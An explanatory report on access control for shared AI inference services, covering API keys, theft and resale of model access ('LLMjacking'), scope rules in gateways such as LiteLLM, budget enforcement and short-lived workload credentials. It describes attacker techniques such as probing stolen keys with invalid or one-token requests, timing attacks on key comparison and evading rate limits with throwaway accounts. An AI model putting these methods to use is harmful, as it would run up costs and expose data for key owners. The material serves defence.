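# Access control for shared AI model hosting: API keys, revocation and request logs

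## How a shared inference service works and how its access is stolen

A shared inference service runs AI models on its own machines and lets many customers use them over the internet. Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI are two large services of this kind, and model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic similarly sell access to their own models. The customer's software sends text to a web address and gets text back, and the customer pays by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word.

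A shared inference service runs requests from many customers, called tenants, on the same processors, because the machines are expensive and most customers alone would leave them idle for much of the day. The host has to work out from each request alone who sent it, what that tenant may do and whom to bill. It does this using a credential, which is any secret or signed document that proves who is calling. The usual credential is an API key, a long random string that a developer copies into a program once and may leave there for years. Since 2024, a trade has developed in stealing these keys and selling the access they give.

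### The path of one request

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service assistant on a shared inference service. When a shopper types a question, the retailer's server sends the service a request containing the retailer's API key, the name of a model, the prompt and a maximum answer length.

The key travels in a line at the top of the request, after the words "Authorization: Bearer". Encryption hides it from anyone on the network between the caller and the host. The host identifies the tenant by comparing the key, or more often a scrambled fingerprint of it, with a table of the keys it has issued. It should refuse any key it cannot validate, but this does not always happen. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the security company Wiz, describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway (a server between callers and model providers that checks, routes and records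 requests). When the component that links models to outside tools received a credential it could not validate, it created an empty permission record with no restrictions instead of refusing the request. The letter x was enough to get in, and Wiz saw attackers try it on its decoy servers.

Once the host has identified the tenant, it checks the credential's scope, meaning the models, adapters, operations and spending it permits. A request that fails this check returns a different error from one that fails later, and thieves have used the difference to test stolen keys. In an attack that the security company Sysdig documented in May 2024, the intruders sent Bedrock requests asking for an answer of minus one tokens. A key without permission would have returned an "access denied" error. Their requests returned an error about the invalid length, so they could infer, without paying for any output,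 that the key had permission and the model was switched on.

The spending check is harder, because the host can count the tokens in the prompt but cannot know how long the answer will be. A careful host reserves enough tokens for the prompt and the longest allowed answer, then releases any that go unused. For a 2,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token limit on the answer, it reserves 3,000. In August 2026, Unit 42, the incident-response group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that many providers do not cap an account's total tokens, so as not to interrupt unpredictable work, and add up the bill at the end of a cycle. Hosts usually limit requests or tokens per minute, but these rate limits do more to protect the machines from overload than to control the customer's bill.

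Next, the host's scheduler picks a machine that already holds the requested model in memory, since loading a large model is slow. It favours machines with short queues and may also favour one that has recently processed the same opening text. The retailer's assistant, for example, sends the same long instructions with every question, so a machine that has already processed them can reuse its intermediate results. The chosen machine batches the request with those of other tenants. Its processors compute the next token for every request in the batch in one pass, repeating this until each answer is complete.

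The retailer may want a model tuned to its own catalogue and tone. A full private copy would need its own machines, so hosts keep one shared base model and store the retailer's changes as an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a weight matrix *W* of the base model stays unchanged, and the layer adds the product of two thin matrices, computing (*W* + *BA*)*x* instead of *Wx*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. One machine can serve many tenants' adapters together by computing *Wx* for the whole batch at once and then adding each tenant's own *BAx* to that tenant's row. This computation works the same way whoever owns the adapter, so the host has to verify ownership at the scope check, before the request reaches the batch. A mistake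 there would let one tenant use a model that another had tuned with its private data.

When the answer ends, the host counts the input and output tokens, multiplies each count by its price and writes a log entry. A usage log records who called which model, when, and with how many tokens, while a content log also includes the prompts and outputs. Sysdig published examples of logs from Amazon's service. One held the key's identifier, the time, the source address, the client software and the model. Another, which the customer has to switch on, held the text and the token counts, which were 16 in and 300 out for a story about a young wizard. A victim of theft who kept only the usage log could see that the model produced 300 tokens but couldn't tell what they were used for.

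### Why holding the key is enough

The host identifies the sender of a request only by the API key. The request labels the key "Bearer" because anyone who holds it can use it. People protect their own logins with a second factor, such as a code on a phone, but an automated server has nobody to enter one. The key is therefore the whole login, and intruders know this. *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes attackers who took over employees' cloud accounts and generated new access keys from them to get around the second factor.

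Some cloud services use a stricter form of authentication, in which the caller signs each request with a secret that never crosses the network. Eavesdroppers cannot steal the secret, but a thief who copies it from a configuration file can sign requests as the owner. Restricting a key to particular network addresses protects better against such theft, and Unit 42 recommends network boundaries for that reason. This restriction suits fixed servers better than laptops or rented machines whose addresses change.

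Attackers find keys in public code repositories and in the code that websites send to browsers, and steal them through phishing and password-stealing malware. Unit 42 worries most about poisoned packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. Once a developer installs one, it steals the credentials it finds and infects the packages that developer publishes next. A customer can also lose a key without making a mistake. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, Wiz, 2026) lists at least nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed break-ins during October 2026. According to public reports, the intruders looked for stored environment variables, the settings where software keeps its keys, and above all for keys to AI services.

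### From a first case to a resale trade

Sysdig's May 2024 report described the first case to be called LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at the owner's expense (LLM stands for large language model). The intruders got in through an unpatched web framework, copied the cloud credentials they found there and ran a script that could test credentials against ten AI services. They also checked whether the account kept content logs. Sysdig found signs of OAI Reverse Proxy, a program that pools many accounts behind one address, and concluded that the intruders aimed to sell access.

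The case became known through Sysdig's estimate that a thief could run up more than $46,000 a day in charges. Sysdig took Bedrock's quota for the Claude 2 model, 500,000 tokens a minute, priced it at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens, and assumed that the thief would use the full quota for 24 hours in four regions, which comes to $46,080. This is a worst case at 2024 prices, and no victim in the report had received such a bill.

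Nine months later, Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) reported measured usage from a proxy whose operator sold 30 days of access for $30. The proxy's public statistics page showed 2.2 billion tokens in about four and a half days, worth $21,868 if every token were billed at the cheaper input price. Sysdig averaged the input and output prices and estimated almost $50,000. The lower figure is probably closer, because most of the traffic must have been input. The page counted 132,651 prompts, or nearly 17,000 tokens per prompt, and models of that period rarely wrote answers even half that long. A high share of input is also what one would expect from long conversations that resend their history at every turn.

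By 2026 victims were receiving bills as large as Sysdig's worst case or larger. Google's Threat Intelligence Group and its incident-response business Mandiant published *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) on 2 November, drawing on intrusions at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the report's figures of more than $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, adds one case of more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or more than 17 a second, and another of a reseller that shifted almost $1 million of model costs to a single company while offering its own customers unlimited access for about $60 a month. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов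 за 8 часов*, names the reseller as Jet Night and presents the calls and the bill as one episode, whereas Sugue presents them as two. A reseller that paid for its own usage would have to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 to cover $1 million of it.

Several of the Google victims had never switched on the AI service that ran up the charges. The thieves had cloud credentials with broad permissions and enabled the models themselves. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one thief got round rate limits by repeatedly creating and deleting short-lived service accounts (accounts for software, not people), while watching the victim's billing page to track the damage. The first test of a stolen key has also become harder to notice. Antipov describes requests capped at one token of output, which succeed, cost almost nothing and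 leave none of the errors that the minus-one trick produced in 2024.

Google found that the work had split between crews that break in and crews that sell access. The sellers run services that pool accounts or keys, often stolen, and sell model access through their own interface. Google calls these services "LLM Mixers", and Unit 42 uses the Chinese market's term, transfer stations. Many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao, and many run on a few open-source programs, mainly new-api and one-api. A buyer pays for credits and sends requests to the reseller's address. The reseller's software checks the buyer's balance, picks a real key from the pool, adjusts the prompt to the format the provider expects, forwards it and charges the buyer for the answer. These are nearly the same steps, in the same order, as on the original shared host, but when the key is stolen, the provider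 bills its owner for the reseller's requests.

In cases that Unit 42 handled, thieves were using exposed credentials in a transfer station within minutes, and nearly $1 million in charges accumulated before the victim discovered and contained the theft. Operators who buy a privileged developer account can issue new keys, add models, remove billing limits, and turn off alerts and logging. A spending limit that an administrator can remove therefore won't stop a thief with administrator access. Unit 42 does not estimate how much of the resold supply is stolen, and it notes that many buyers are developers looking for a bargain.

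The largest count of attacks comes from *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), which reports on decoy AI servers that the company Pillar Security ran in December 2025 and January 2026. The decoys drew 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day. Cohen and Fogel traced part of the traffic to a chain in which bots scanned the internet for AI servers, a group tied to the site silver.inc tested what the bots had found, typically two to eight hours later, and silver.inc sold the access at discounts of 40 to 60 per cent. These attackers mostly sought servers that required no credential, such as copies of the model-running program Ollama left open on its standard port. By late January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate campaign seeking a way into companies' internal systems. The sessions are therefore good evidence of demand for free inference but poor evidence about stolen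 keys. Cohen and Fogel expect that simply requiring a key would eliminate opportunistic attacks of the silver.inc type.

All of these companies sell security products or services. Mandiant and Unit 42 see the victims who call for help, who are likely to be those with the largest bills. None of the figures measures the share of keys stolen in a year or the typical loss.

### What the theft does, and to whom

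The best-documented harm is the bill. The tenant is charged the host's full price, and Unit 42 says that victims have very little recourse to recover the money and that a small business could go bankrupt. Individuals face smaller bills. After the October break-in at OpenCode, a coding tool, users reported charges of hundreds to thousands of dollars, according to Read and McCarthy, who relied only on social-media posts.

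Stolen access and exposed data are separate losses, because a key that can only request inference does not by itself let a thief read what other people have sent. The risk to data depends on what else the credential opens, such as stored files, training sets and content logs, and on what the host keeps. Fireworks AI, a model host with more than 10,000 customers, suffered both kinds of loss. 杨 (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that attackers who wanted model access to resell used stolen internal credentials on 6 October to reach secrets that a small number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs. They returned on 23 and 24 October through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, lists billing details, invoices and datasets among the losses, and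 杨 adds unfinished model weights.

Fireworks found no evidence that live prompts or outputs had leaked, since its inference service keeps none by default. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Notion, a workspace application that used Fireworks, told its customers that intruders had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than one per cent of its workspaces. Most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular user or workspace. Both companies' statements can be true if the transcripts came from stored data rather than live traffic, because a host's promise to retain nothing from inference does not cover data it stores for other purposes. Buyers of stolen access also face risks, because the reseller handles every conversation and can search it for secrets or send the prompt to a cheaper model without telling them.

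Resale also gives people access to powerful models that the developer has barred them from using. Unit 42 names regional restrictions, along with price, as a reason for the grey market, and says that rival states can use transfer stations to gather material for training their own models. OpenCode and a second coding company, CommandCode, have blamed their October break-ins on attempts at distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The companies made these attributions themselves, within weeks of the break-ins. Stolen keys certainly do reach strong models. In one theft that Read and McCarthy traced, the key worked for every model the thieves tried, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, except Anthropic's Claude Fable. In each such case the host's records show the request under the victim's name, so a ban on the real user can't be enforced. Microsoft has sued people it accuses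 of using stolen credentials to make abusive images with its services.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that stolen access leaves less capacity for other tenants. Sysdig pointed out in 2024 that a thief who uses up a quota locks the owner out, but that harms only the owner. Whether other tenants suffer depends on the host's size and rate limits. The theft that Read and McCarthy traced produced about 800,000 calls in thirty hours, or roughly seven a second. The key's policy let the thieves spread those calls across many regions, and Bedrock throttled only about six per cent of them. Other tenants of a large cloud probably would not notice that much traffic. It could leave less capacity for others on a small host with only a few machines for a popular model, though none of these investigations measured a slowdown. They did record other harm to bystanders. Fireworks temporarily shut off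 self-service uploads and downloads of datasets for batch jobs and training while it secured its systems, and Zeabur, another of the October victims, is closing down.

Proposals for defence differ over where along a request's path to place the main barrier. Some would restrict each key to named models and a fixed budget, to limit what a thief can do with a stolen copy. Others would replace stored long-lasting keys with ones that expire after minutes or hours, which leaves a thief little time to use them. A third group would keep the provider key, which opens the model service, on a single guarded gateway server and give developers and applications substitute keys that work only at the gateway. A fourth wants hosts to check the customer behind the key, because protecting a credential does not help if the person who bought it should never have had access.

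## Narrow keys: limiting each key to named models and a budget

Owners cannot prevent every leak, since some keys escape through break-ins at other companies, so supporters of narrow keys focus on limiting what a thief can do with a stolen one. Suppose the retailer's customer-service assistant calls one adapter, sends its requests from two servers and costs about $40 a day. Its key could permit only that adapter, only from those two servers' addresses, and only up to $50 a day. A thief who copied the key could not use it from anywhere else. A thief who took over one of the servers would get at most $50 a day of access to a chatbot tuned to the retailer's catalogue. This would be of little use to an access reseller, whose buyers want the strongest general models.

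Limiting a key to named models and a budget follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its job requires. The limits restrict a leaked key even before anyone notices the leak, and they also stop a legitimate program that is stuck in a loop. They are easy to adopt because the application keeps sending the same kind of key in the same kind of request.

### How a host makes and checks a key

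API keys usually start with a fixed prefix. Anthropic's keys start with "sk-ant-api", according to its *Authentication* documentation page, and keys from LLM Gateway, a service that routes requests to many model providers, start with "llmgtwy_". The prefix is public and adds no protection by itself, but it lets companies such as GitGuardian recognise leaked keys in public code and warn their owners. The random part makes the key hard to guess, since 32 random letters and digits give 62³², or about 2 × 10⁵⁷, possible keys.

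LLM Gateway shows a new key in full only once, then stores a fingerprint of it. It computes the fingerprint with HMAC-SHA-256, which combines the key with the gateway's secret to produce 256 bits that cannot be turned back into the key. An intruder who copies the fingerprints therefore gets no working keys, and an owner who loses a key has to generate a new one.

If a server compares keys carelessly, an attacker can work out a valid key by timing its responses. Ordinary string comparison stops at the first character that differs, so a program takes very slightly longer to reject a guess whose first ten characters are right than one whose first character is wrong. In October 2025, GitHub's *vLLM is vulnerable to timing attack at bearer auth* (2025) disclosed this flaw in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. An attacker can try each possible first character, keep the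 one with the slowest average response and move on to the second character. For a key of 32 letters and digits, that means at most 62 × 32 = 1,984 different guesses instead of 2 × 10⁵⁷. The attacker has to send each guess a great many times, because the differences are tiny compared with ordinary variation in network delay.

The flaw affected servers that relied on vLLM's own key check. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59425* (2025), its entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, lists 0.11.0rc2 as the version that fixed it. The standard remedy is a constant-time comparison, which checks every character even after a mismatch, so the response time no longer depends on how much of the guess was right. Comparing keyed fingerprints also helps, because an attacker who doesn't know the gateway's secret cannot choose guesses whose fingerprints begin with the right characters.

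### Which models a key may call

Several people may have set rules about which models a key's scope includes. LiteLLM's *How Key-Based Auth Works* explains how the open-source gateway combines them for its virtual keys, which are valid only at the gateway. Write *K* for the set of models on the key's list, *T* for the team's list and *M* for any list that an administrator has set for that person within the team. A key attached to a team can call the models in

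*K* ∩ *T* ∩ *M*,

that is, the models that appear in all three. A key without a team has to pass its own list and its owner's general list instead. The owner's general list has no effect on requests made for a team.

In one LiteLLM example, a key lists only gpt-6.1-sol and its team lists only azure-gpt-3.5. The lists have no model in common, so the key cannot call either model. This may surprise the developer, but it means that developers cannot create keys with more access than their team has, and that an administrator who shortens the team's list narrows every key in the team at once. LLM Gateway similarly has rules for teams, members and keys, and each level can only narrow the access allowed by the level above. An administrator can also deny a model outright, which overrides any rule that allows it.

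LiteLLM makes one exception to the rule that a key can use only the models on both its own list and its team's. An administrator can attach a "unified access group" to a key, and the group can grant models outside the team's direct list if it also authorises that key or team. Anyone who reviews a key by comparing the two lists will miss these grants.

An empty model list is a bigger trap. In LiteLLM it means "no restriction at this layer", so the key can call whatever the other layers permit, whereas a strict intersection of the lists would leave it no models to call. An administrator who retires a key by deleting its models one at a time narrows its access until the last deletion, which opens the team's whole list. If the team's list is also empty and no rule restricts the member, the key can call every model on the gateway. An empty list is also easy to create by accident. An example in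 LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* creates a key by specifying only a person and a team, and the new key has an empty model list, no budget of its own and no expiry date.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, chose the opposite convention. According to xAI's *Accounts and Authorization*, a key with an empty permission list fails on every request until someone grants it both models and endpoints (the web addresses for particular operations, such as chat or image generation). Forgetting to set the list under xAI's rule breaks the application at once, and the developer fixes it. Forgetting under LiteLLM's rule produces an application that works perfectly and a key that is far too broad, which nobody has a reason to notice before a theft. AMD follows LiteLLM's convention in its AI Workbench, where a key with no chosen models can reach everything in its project.

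Even with a safe default, developers can widen a key in one step. xAI accepts an asterisk for "all models" and another for "all endpoints", and the example in its *Using Management API* creates a key with both. A developer who copies the example gets a key that is limited to 100 requests a minute but works for every model open to the team.

Long lists of exact model names are tedious to maintain, so gateways offer groups. In an example from LiteLLM's *Model Access Groups*, an administrator creates a group called "production-models" with two models in it and gives a key access to the group. When the administrator later adds a third model, gemini-3.8-flash, the key can call it immediately without being edited, because LiteLLM looks up the group's members at each request. A pattern such as "openai/*" also gives a key access to models that did not exist when the key was approved. Groups save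 a great deal of work when an organisation has hundreds of keys and providers release models often. However, anyone who edits a group changes the scope of every key with access to it, including keys that other people reviewed as narrow and may have placed in less protected locations.

The error message for a refused request can help someone who has stolen a key. In an example from LiteLLM's *Restrict Model Access*, a request for a forbidden model returns an error that lists the models the team may use, so a thief who guesses wrong once learns which models to request. Anthropic avoids this kind of leak for workspaces, the compartments into which a customer divides its account, by returning the same "not found" error whether the workspace doesn't exist or the key isn't allowed to enter it.

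### Operations, addresses and lifetime

Hosts differ in what they let a customer restrict, and in whether the restriction applies to a single key or to something larger. At OpenAI, a user can give each key full permissions (the default), read-only permissions or a custom set for each endpoint, according to *Assign API Key Permissions*. Model restrictions apply to the project that contains the key, according to OpenAI's *Admin APIs*, so a customer who wants two applications to have access to different models has to put them in different projects. Each project can have an allow list or a deny list, which can include the customer's own fine-tuned models. An allow list is safer, because a deny list leaves every newly released model open until someone adds it.

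An Anthropic API key created for one workspace cannot read the files or batch jobs of another. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, a customer can also cap each workspace's monthly spending and its requests and tokens per minute. As of June 2026, customers could not set these limits on the Default Workspace, which every organisation has, so only the organisation-wide limits applied to keys there. An organisation can have at most 100 active workspaces, which limits how finely a large company can divide its spending.

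Several smaller hosts attach model lists to the key itself. Novita AI suggests giving a contractor a separate key that can call only the agreed models, and AMD lets a customer limit a key to particular deployments (running copies of a model). This is the most direct way to limit a key to one adapter, if the host gives the adapter its own name or deployment. A list that names only the base model does not separate one tenant's adapter from another's.

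| Service | Limits on the key itself | Limits on a wider unit, such as a project or team | Access if nobody sets a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | endpoints, expiry date | models (including fine-tuned ones), network addresses, monthly spending, longest key lifetime | all endpoints |
| Anthropic | workspace, expiry date | monthly spending, requests and tokens per minute | up to the organisation's limits |
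| xAI | models, endpoints, expiry date, requests and tokens per minute | models open to the team | none |
| AMD | model deployments, expiry date | deployments in the project | every deployment in the project |
| LLM Gateway | models, providers, price, network addresses, expiry date, spending | models, providers, price and network addresses | every model and provider |

OpenAI's *IP allowlist* restricts where requests may come from. It accepts up to 50 addresses or ranges, and OpenAI warns that a change can take 15 minutes to take effect. Unlike model lists, IP allowlists do not combine. A project's own active list replaces the organisation's, so a strict company-wide list does not apply to a project with a looser one. LLM Gateway offers address rules only on its enterprise plan and refuses a request if it cannot determine the caller's address. When customers run the gateway themselves, it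 reads the address by default from the request's X-Forwarded-For header, which a caller can forge unless a server in front of the gateway overwrites it.

An expiry date limits how long someone who finds a forgotten key can use it. Anthropic offers lifetimes of 3 hours, 1, 7 or 30 days, a custom period or "Never", but "Never" is unavailable if the organisation sets a maximum. Mistral, a French model developer, enforces such a maximum on its servers however a key is created, and shortens any expiry date beyond it, according to Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy*. LLM Gateway's keys never expire unless the customer chooses a lifetime when creating them.

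### A budget that holds when requests arrive together

A model list limits what a thief can call, and a budget limits how much. A strict budget reserves money in the same way that a careful host reserves tokens. It should admit a request only if

spent + reserved + maximum cost ≤ cap,

where

maximum cost = input tokens × input price + output limit × output price.

"Spent" is the cost of finished requests, and "reserved" is the sum of the maximum costs of those still running. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the retailer's 2,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token limit on the answer costs at most $0.006 + $0.015 = $0.021. If its key has a $10 cap with $9.96 already spent, one request brings the total to $9.981, and the host admits it. A second, arriving while the first is still running, would bring the total to $10.002, so the host refuses it. If the first answer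 ends after 300 tokens, that request has cost only $0.0105. The host releases the rest of the reservation, and a third request fits under the cap.

The reserved term matters most when many requests arrive at once, as they do when a reseller pools buyers behind one key. Suppose a coding tool sends requests with 100,000 input tokens and up to 8,000 output tokens, each costing at most $0.42. The key has spent $9.50 of its $10 when 100 of these requests arrive in the same instant. If the host reserves nothing, it adds each request's $0.42 to the same $9.50, gets $9.92, which is within the cap, and admits all 100. Together they can cost $42, which brings the total to $51.50, more than five times the cap. If the host instead reserves each request's maximum cost as it admits it, the first request brings the total to $9.92. A second would bring it to $10.34, so the host refuses the other 99.

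For this to work, the host has to check the total and add the reservation in one step that no other request can interrupt. *Budget Enforcement* describes how Hadrian, an experimental gateway, does this, using a shared store that does both together when the gateway runs on several machines. According to Hadrian's documentation, 100 simultaneous requests cannot exceed the budget by more than the overage the customer has allowed. This is true only if no request costs more than its reservation, and by default Hadrian reserves a flat 10 cents for each. On an unused $10 budget, 100 of the coding requests would reserve exactly $10, pass the check and cost up to $42.

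An optional LiteLLM setting, described in the *v1.101.0rc1* release notes, uses the worst-case estimate instead and refuses a request if its input plus its output limit could cost more than the remaining budget. Without the setting, LiteLLM runs such a request with a smaller reservation and risks exceeding the budget. The setting also refuses some requests that would have stayed within budget. When a request gives no output limit, LiteLLM assumes about 16,000 output tokens, which would cost $0.24 at the price above, while a 300-token answer costs less than half a cent. Setting a realistic output limit in each request avoids most of these unnecessary refusals.

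Model providers are less strict. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends monthly limits with hard enforcement, but warns that spending may slightly exceed the limit because enforcement is not instant. It also notes that spending alerts alone do not stop traffic. A slight excess is unimportant for a customer whose cap is a few thousand dollars, but a customer may also mistake alerts for a cap, which is more serious.

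Budgets also fail because of defaults and bugs. LiteLLM sets no budget on a key by default. Without a database, it cannot track spending, so it skips the gateway-wide budget and keeps serving requests, with only a warning at startup. Hadrian is safer because it refuses requests on budgeted keys when its store is missing. In LiteLLM's *v1.84.4*, the developers reported fixing a fault in the job that resets budgets at the end of each period. For keys created in the web interface, the fault had frozen the recorded spending and briefly let requests exceed the budget.

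A shorter budget period reduces how much a thief can spend at once. If a key is capped at $100 a month, a thief can spend all $100 in the first hour. LiteLLM lets a customer add a second cap to the same key, such as $10 a day. Its daily budgets reset at midnight UTC, so a thief who starts just before then can still spend $20 within minutes. An intruder who can create more keys can get around a cap on one key, so LiteLLM's paid version offers a limit for each model across all of one person's keys. OpenAI and xAI require separate credentials for administration, so a thief with only an ordinary key cannot raise its limits.

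A tight budget can turn a stolen key into an outage, because the host refuses the owner's requests too once the thief has spent the day's allowance. A retailer whose customer-service assistant stops working may lose more money than the stolen tokens would have cost. Giving each application its own key limits the damage to one application, and LLM Gateway can warn the owner before the cap is reached, at 80% by default. An owner who values continuity will still set the cap well above normal use, which lets a thief spend the difference.

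### Old map keys that opened Gemini

A key's access can grow after it is issued if its scope depends on settings elsewhere, as happened with Google's API keys. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that for years Google told developers to paste these keys into public web pages, for instance to display a map. The keys identified the project to bill and gave no access to private data. Google later used keys of the same format for its Gemini models. When a developer enabled Gemini in a project, existing keys in that project could gain access to it, with no warning to the owner. By default a new key was "unrestricted", so it worked for every service enabled in the project, including any enabled later.

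Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes software that finds leaked secrets. The company searched a November 2025 archive of public web pages and found 2,863 live keys that gave access to Gemini. Some belonged to banks, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. A stranger who copied such a key could read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini and run models at the owner's expense. Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Google first replied that the behaviour was intended, but accepted the report as a bug on 2 December after seeing examples from its own sites.

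Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month. Someone obtained its key on 11 or 12 February 2026 and ran up $82,314.44 in about two days, using Google's image and text models. Google pointed out that customers are responsible for protecting their credentials and had not reduced the bill by early March. The developers do not know how the key leaked, so the case may have nothing to do with keys on web pages. It also happened before Truffle Security's findings were widely known, as PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* dates their publication to 26 February.

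However the thieves got the key, the loss was so large because there was no effective cap. A strict monthly budget of $360, twice the company's normal spending, would have limited the loss to less than half a per cent of the bill. A list of allowed models would have helped only if the thieves wanted models that the company did not use. For keys that really did come from map widgets, the right restriction was simpler, because a key limited to the map service could not have called Gemini.

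Google has since made that kind of restriction compulsory, announcing that the Gemini API stopped accepting unrestricted keys from 19 June 2026. The replacement is an "auth key" that acts as a particular service account and by default works only for the Gemini API, according to a copy of Google's documentation from that month kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026). Google planned to reject all of the older standard keys from September 2026. Truffle Security considers the core problem solved because enabling a new service can no longer turn a map key into a Gemini key (*Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue*, 2026). However, a thief who obtains an auth key can still spend the owner's money on Gemini until a budget, the owner or Google's leak detection stops it.

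The change also shows why hosts are slow to narrow keys that are already in use, even though leaving them alone keeps the exposure. Tightening old keys breaks some working applications. Google's new keys begin with "AQ." where the old ones began with "AIza", and in *AQ. prefix API key returns 401*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer reported that Google's own Python library rejected the new format and asked for the old keys back. Google replied that its AI Studio would now issue only the new kind.

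### The leaked keys to xAI's private models

A broad key can cause harm that doesn't appear on a bill. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported in May that a member of xAI's technical staff had published an API key in a public code repository. GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned and private models, including unreleased versions of Grok. The name of one, grok-spacex-2024-11-04, suggested that xAI had built it for SpaceX. GitGuardian had warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. The repository disappeared a few hours after GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

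In July 2025, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency published a short script, agent.py, that contained an xAI key. The key gave access to at least 52 models, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). The newest, grok-4-0709, was four days old when the key leaked. Such access would be expected if the key covered every model its account could reach, as an "all models" wildcard does. The owner removed the script after a warning, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its report.

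KrebsOnSecurity found no sign that anyone had misused either key, so the two leaks show only how much a key can expose. A budget would have done little to stop a thief who wanted the private models, because a few cheap prompts may be enough to extract what a model learned from a company's internal data. A model list that limited each key to one public model would have made both leaks almost harmless to xAI's secrets, even with the 59-day delay. xAI's current documentation describes this control, but neither report establishes whether it was available for those keys in 2025.

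A narrow list of models protects much less when the application needs the strongest model. A coding assistant's key might name only one model, but that may be the one a reseller's buyers want. If the assistant has a budget of $500 a day, its stolen key is worth up to $500 a day to the thief, or $15,000 over a month if nobody notices. The owner's remaining protection is to shorten how long the stolen key works.

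## Short-lived credentials in place of stored keys

Each time an API key expires, someone has to create a new one and copy it into every program that uses it, so owners tend to choose long lifetimes. Supporters of short-lived credentials want to remove the copying. A program proves its identity to the model provider, receives a credential that lasts minutes or hours, and repeats the exchange for as long as it runs.

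### The case against stored keys

Under this scheme, a program's settings contain only identifiers, such as the names of an account and the rule that lets the program use it, so publishing them in a code repository does not expose a secret. Someone who copies the identifiers cannot use them to get access, because they cannot prove that their request comes from that program. If the xAI employee who published a working key in 2025 had used this scheme, they would have published only identifiers.

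Attackers look for credentials in files. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026), describes decoy servers whose files held canary credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A canary credential is a fake that raises an alarm when someone uses it. Over six days in August and September 2026, six Google Cloud machines took 53 of them. The machines requested files by name, including those where developers keep OpenAI and Anthropic keys and where coding assistants store their settings. A server that obtains its credentials by exchange has no keys in such files.

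A short life also makes a stolen credential hard to resell. Access resellers sell by the month, and a reseller would need 720 consecutive one-hour credentials to serve one customer for 30 days. In practice, the thief would have to keep control of the victim's machine instead of copying a key once. With the coding assistant's daily budget of $500, a stolen one-hour credential could cost its owner at most $500, or $1,000 if the hour includes the daily reset. A credential found later in an old log or on a discarded laptop will have expired.

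### How a program exchanges its identity for a credential

The method depends on workload identity, an identity that a platform gives to a running program instead of a person. A cloud platform records which machine it started and which account the owner attached to it, so it can confirm the program's identity without a password.

The program first asks its platform for a signed identity document. On Google Cloud it asks the metadata server, which programs can reach only from inside Google's machines. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Google Cloud* gives an example document that names Google as the issuer, OpenAI's API as the audience and, as the subject, a 21-digit number that identifies the program's account at Google. The document expires an hour after Google issues it. Google signs it with a private key and publishes the matching public key, so anyone can check that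 the document came from Google.

The program then sends the document to OpenAI and specifies which OpenAI service account to act as. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, the company checks the signature, expiry, issuer and audience before it compares the document with the customer's rules. Anyone can run a service that signs documents, so OpenAI accepts only issuers that the customer has registered. A program may send identity documents to several services, and the audience check prevents a dishonest service from passing one on to OpenAI and acting as the program.

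The subject check is the easiest to get wrong. Google signs documents for all of its customers under the same issuer name, and the program requesting a document chooses its audience. A rule that checked only those two fields would admit anyone with a Google Cloud account. OpenAI therefore recommends matching the subject, which is stable and unique. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a similar exchange, in which every rule must include a condition on the subject or some other detail of the document.

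A rule can also be too loose about the subject. GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts whenever a project's code changes, issues identity documents that name the repository and branch. In an example in OpenAI's *Workload identity federation*, one line of the rule requires a given repository and another requires its main branch. Without the second line, anyone allowed to add a branch could write a script there and obtain a credential. OpenAI also permits a wildcard at the end of a value. The pattern "repo:my-org/\*" covers one organisation, but "repo:my-org\*" would also cover a stranger's organisation called my-org-2. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes a real breach in which attackers abused OpenID Connect, the standard behind these documents, to move from a software-building system into a cloud account.

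If the document passes, the provider returns a credential with an expiry time and a scope. OpenAI's credential lasts an hour at most and never outlives the identity document. Anthropic allows slightly more. If the customer's rule sets a lifetime of *R* seconds and the document has *J* seconds left, the credential lasts

max(60, min(*R*, 2*J*)) seconds.

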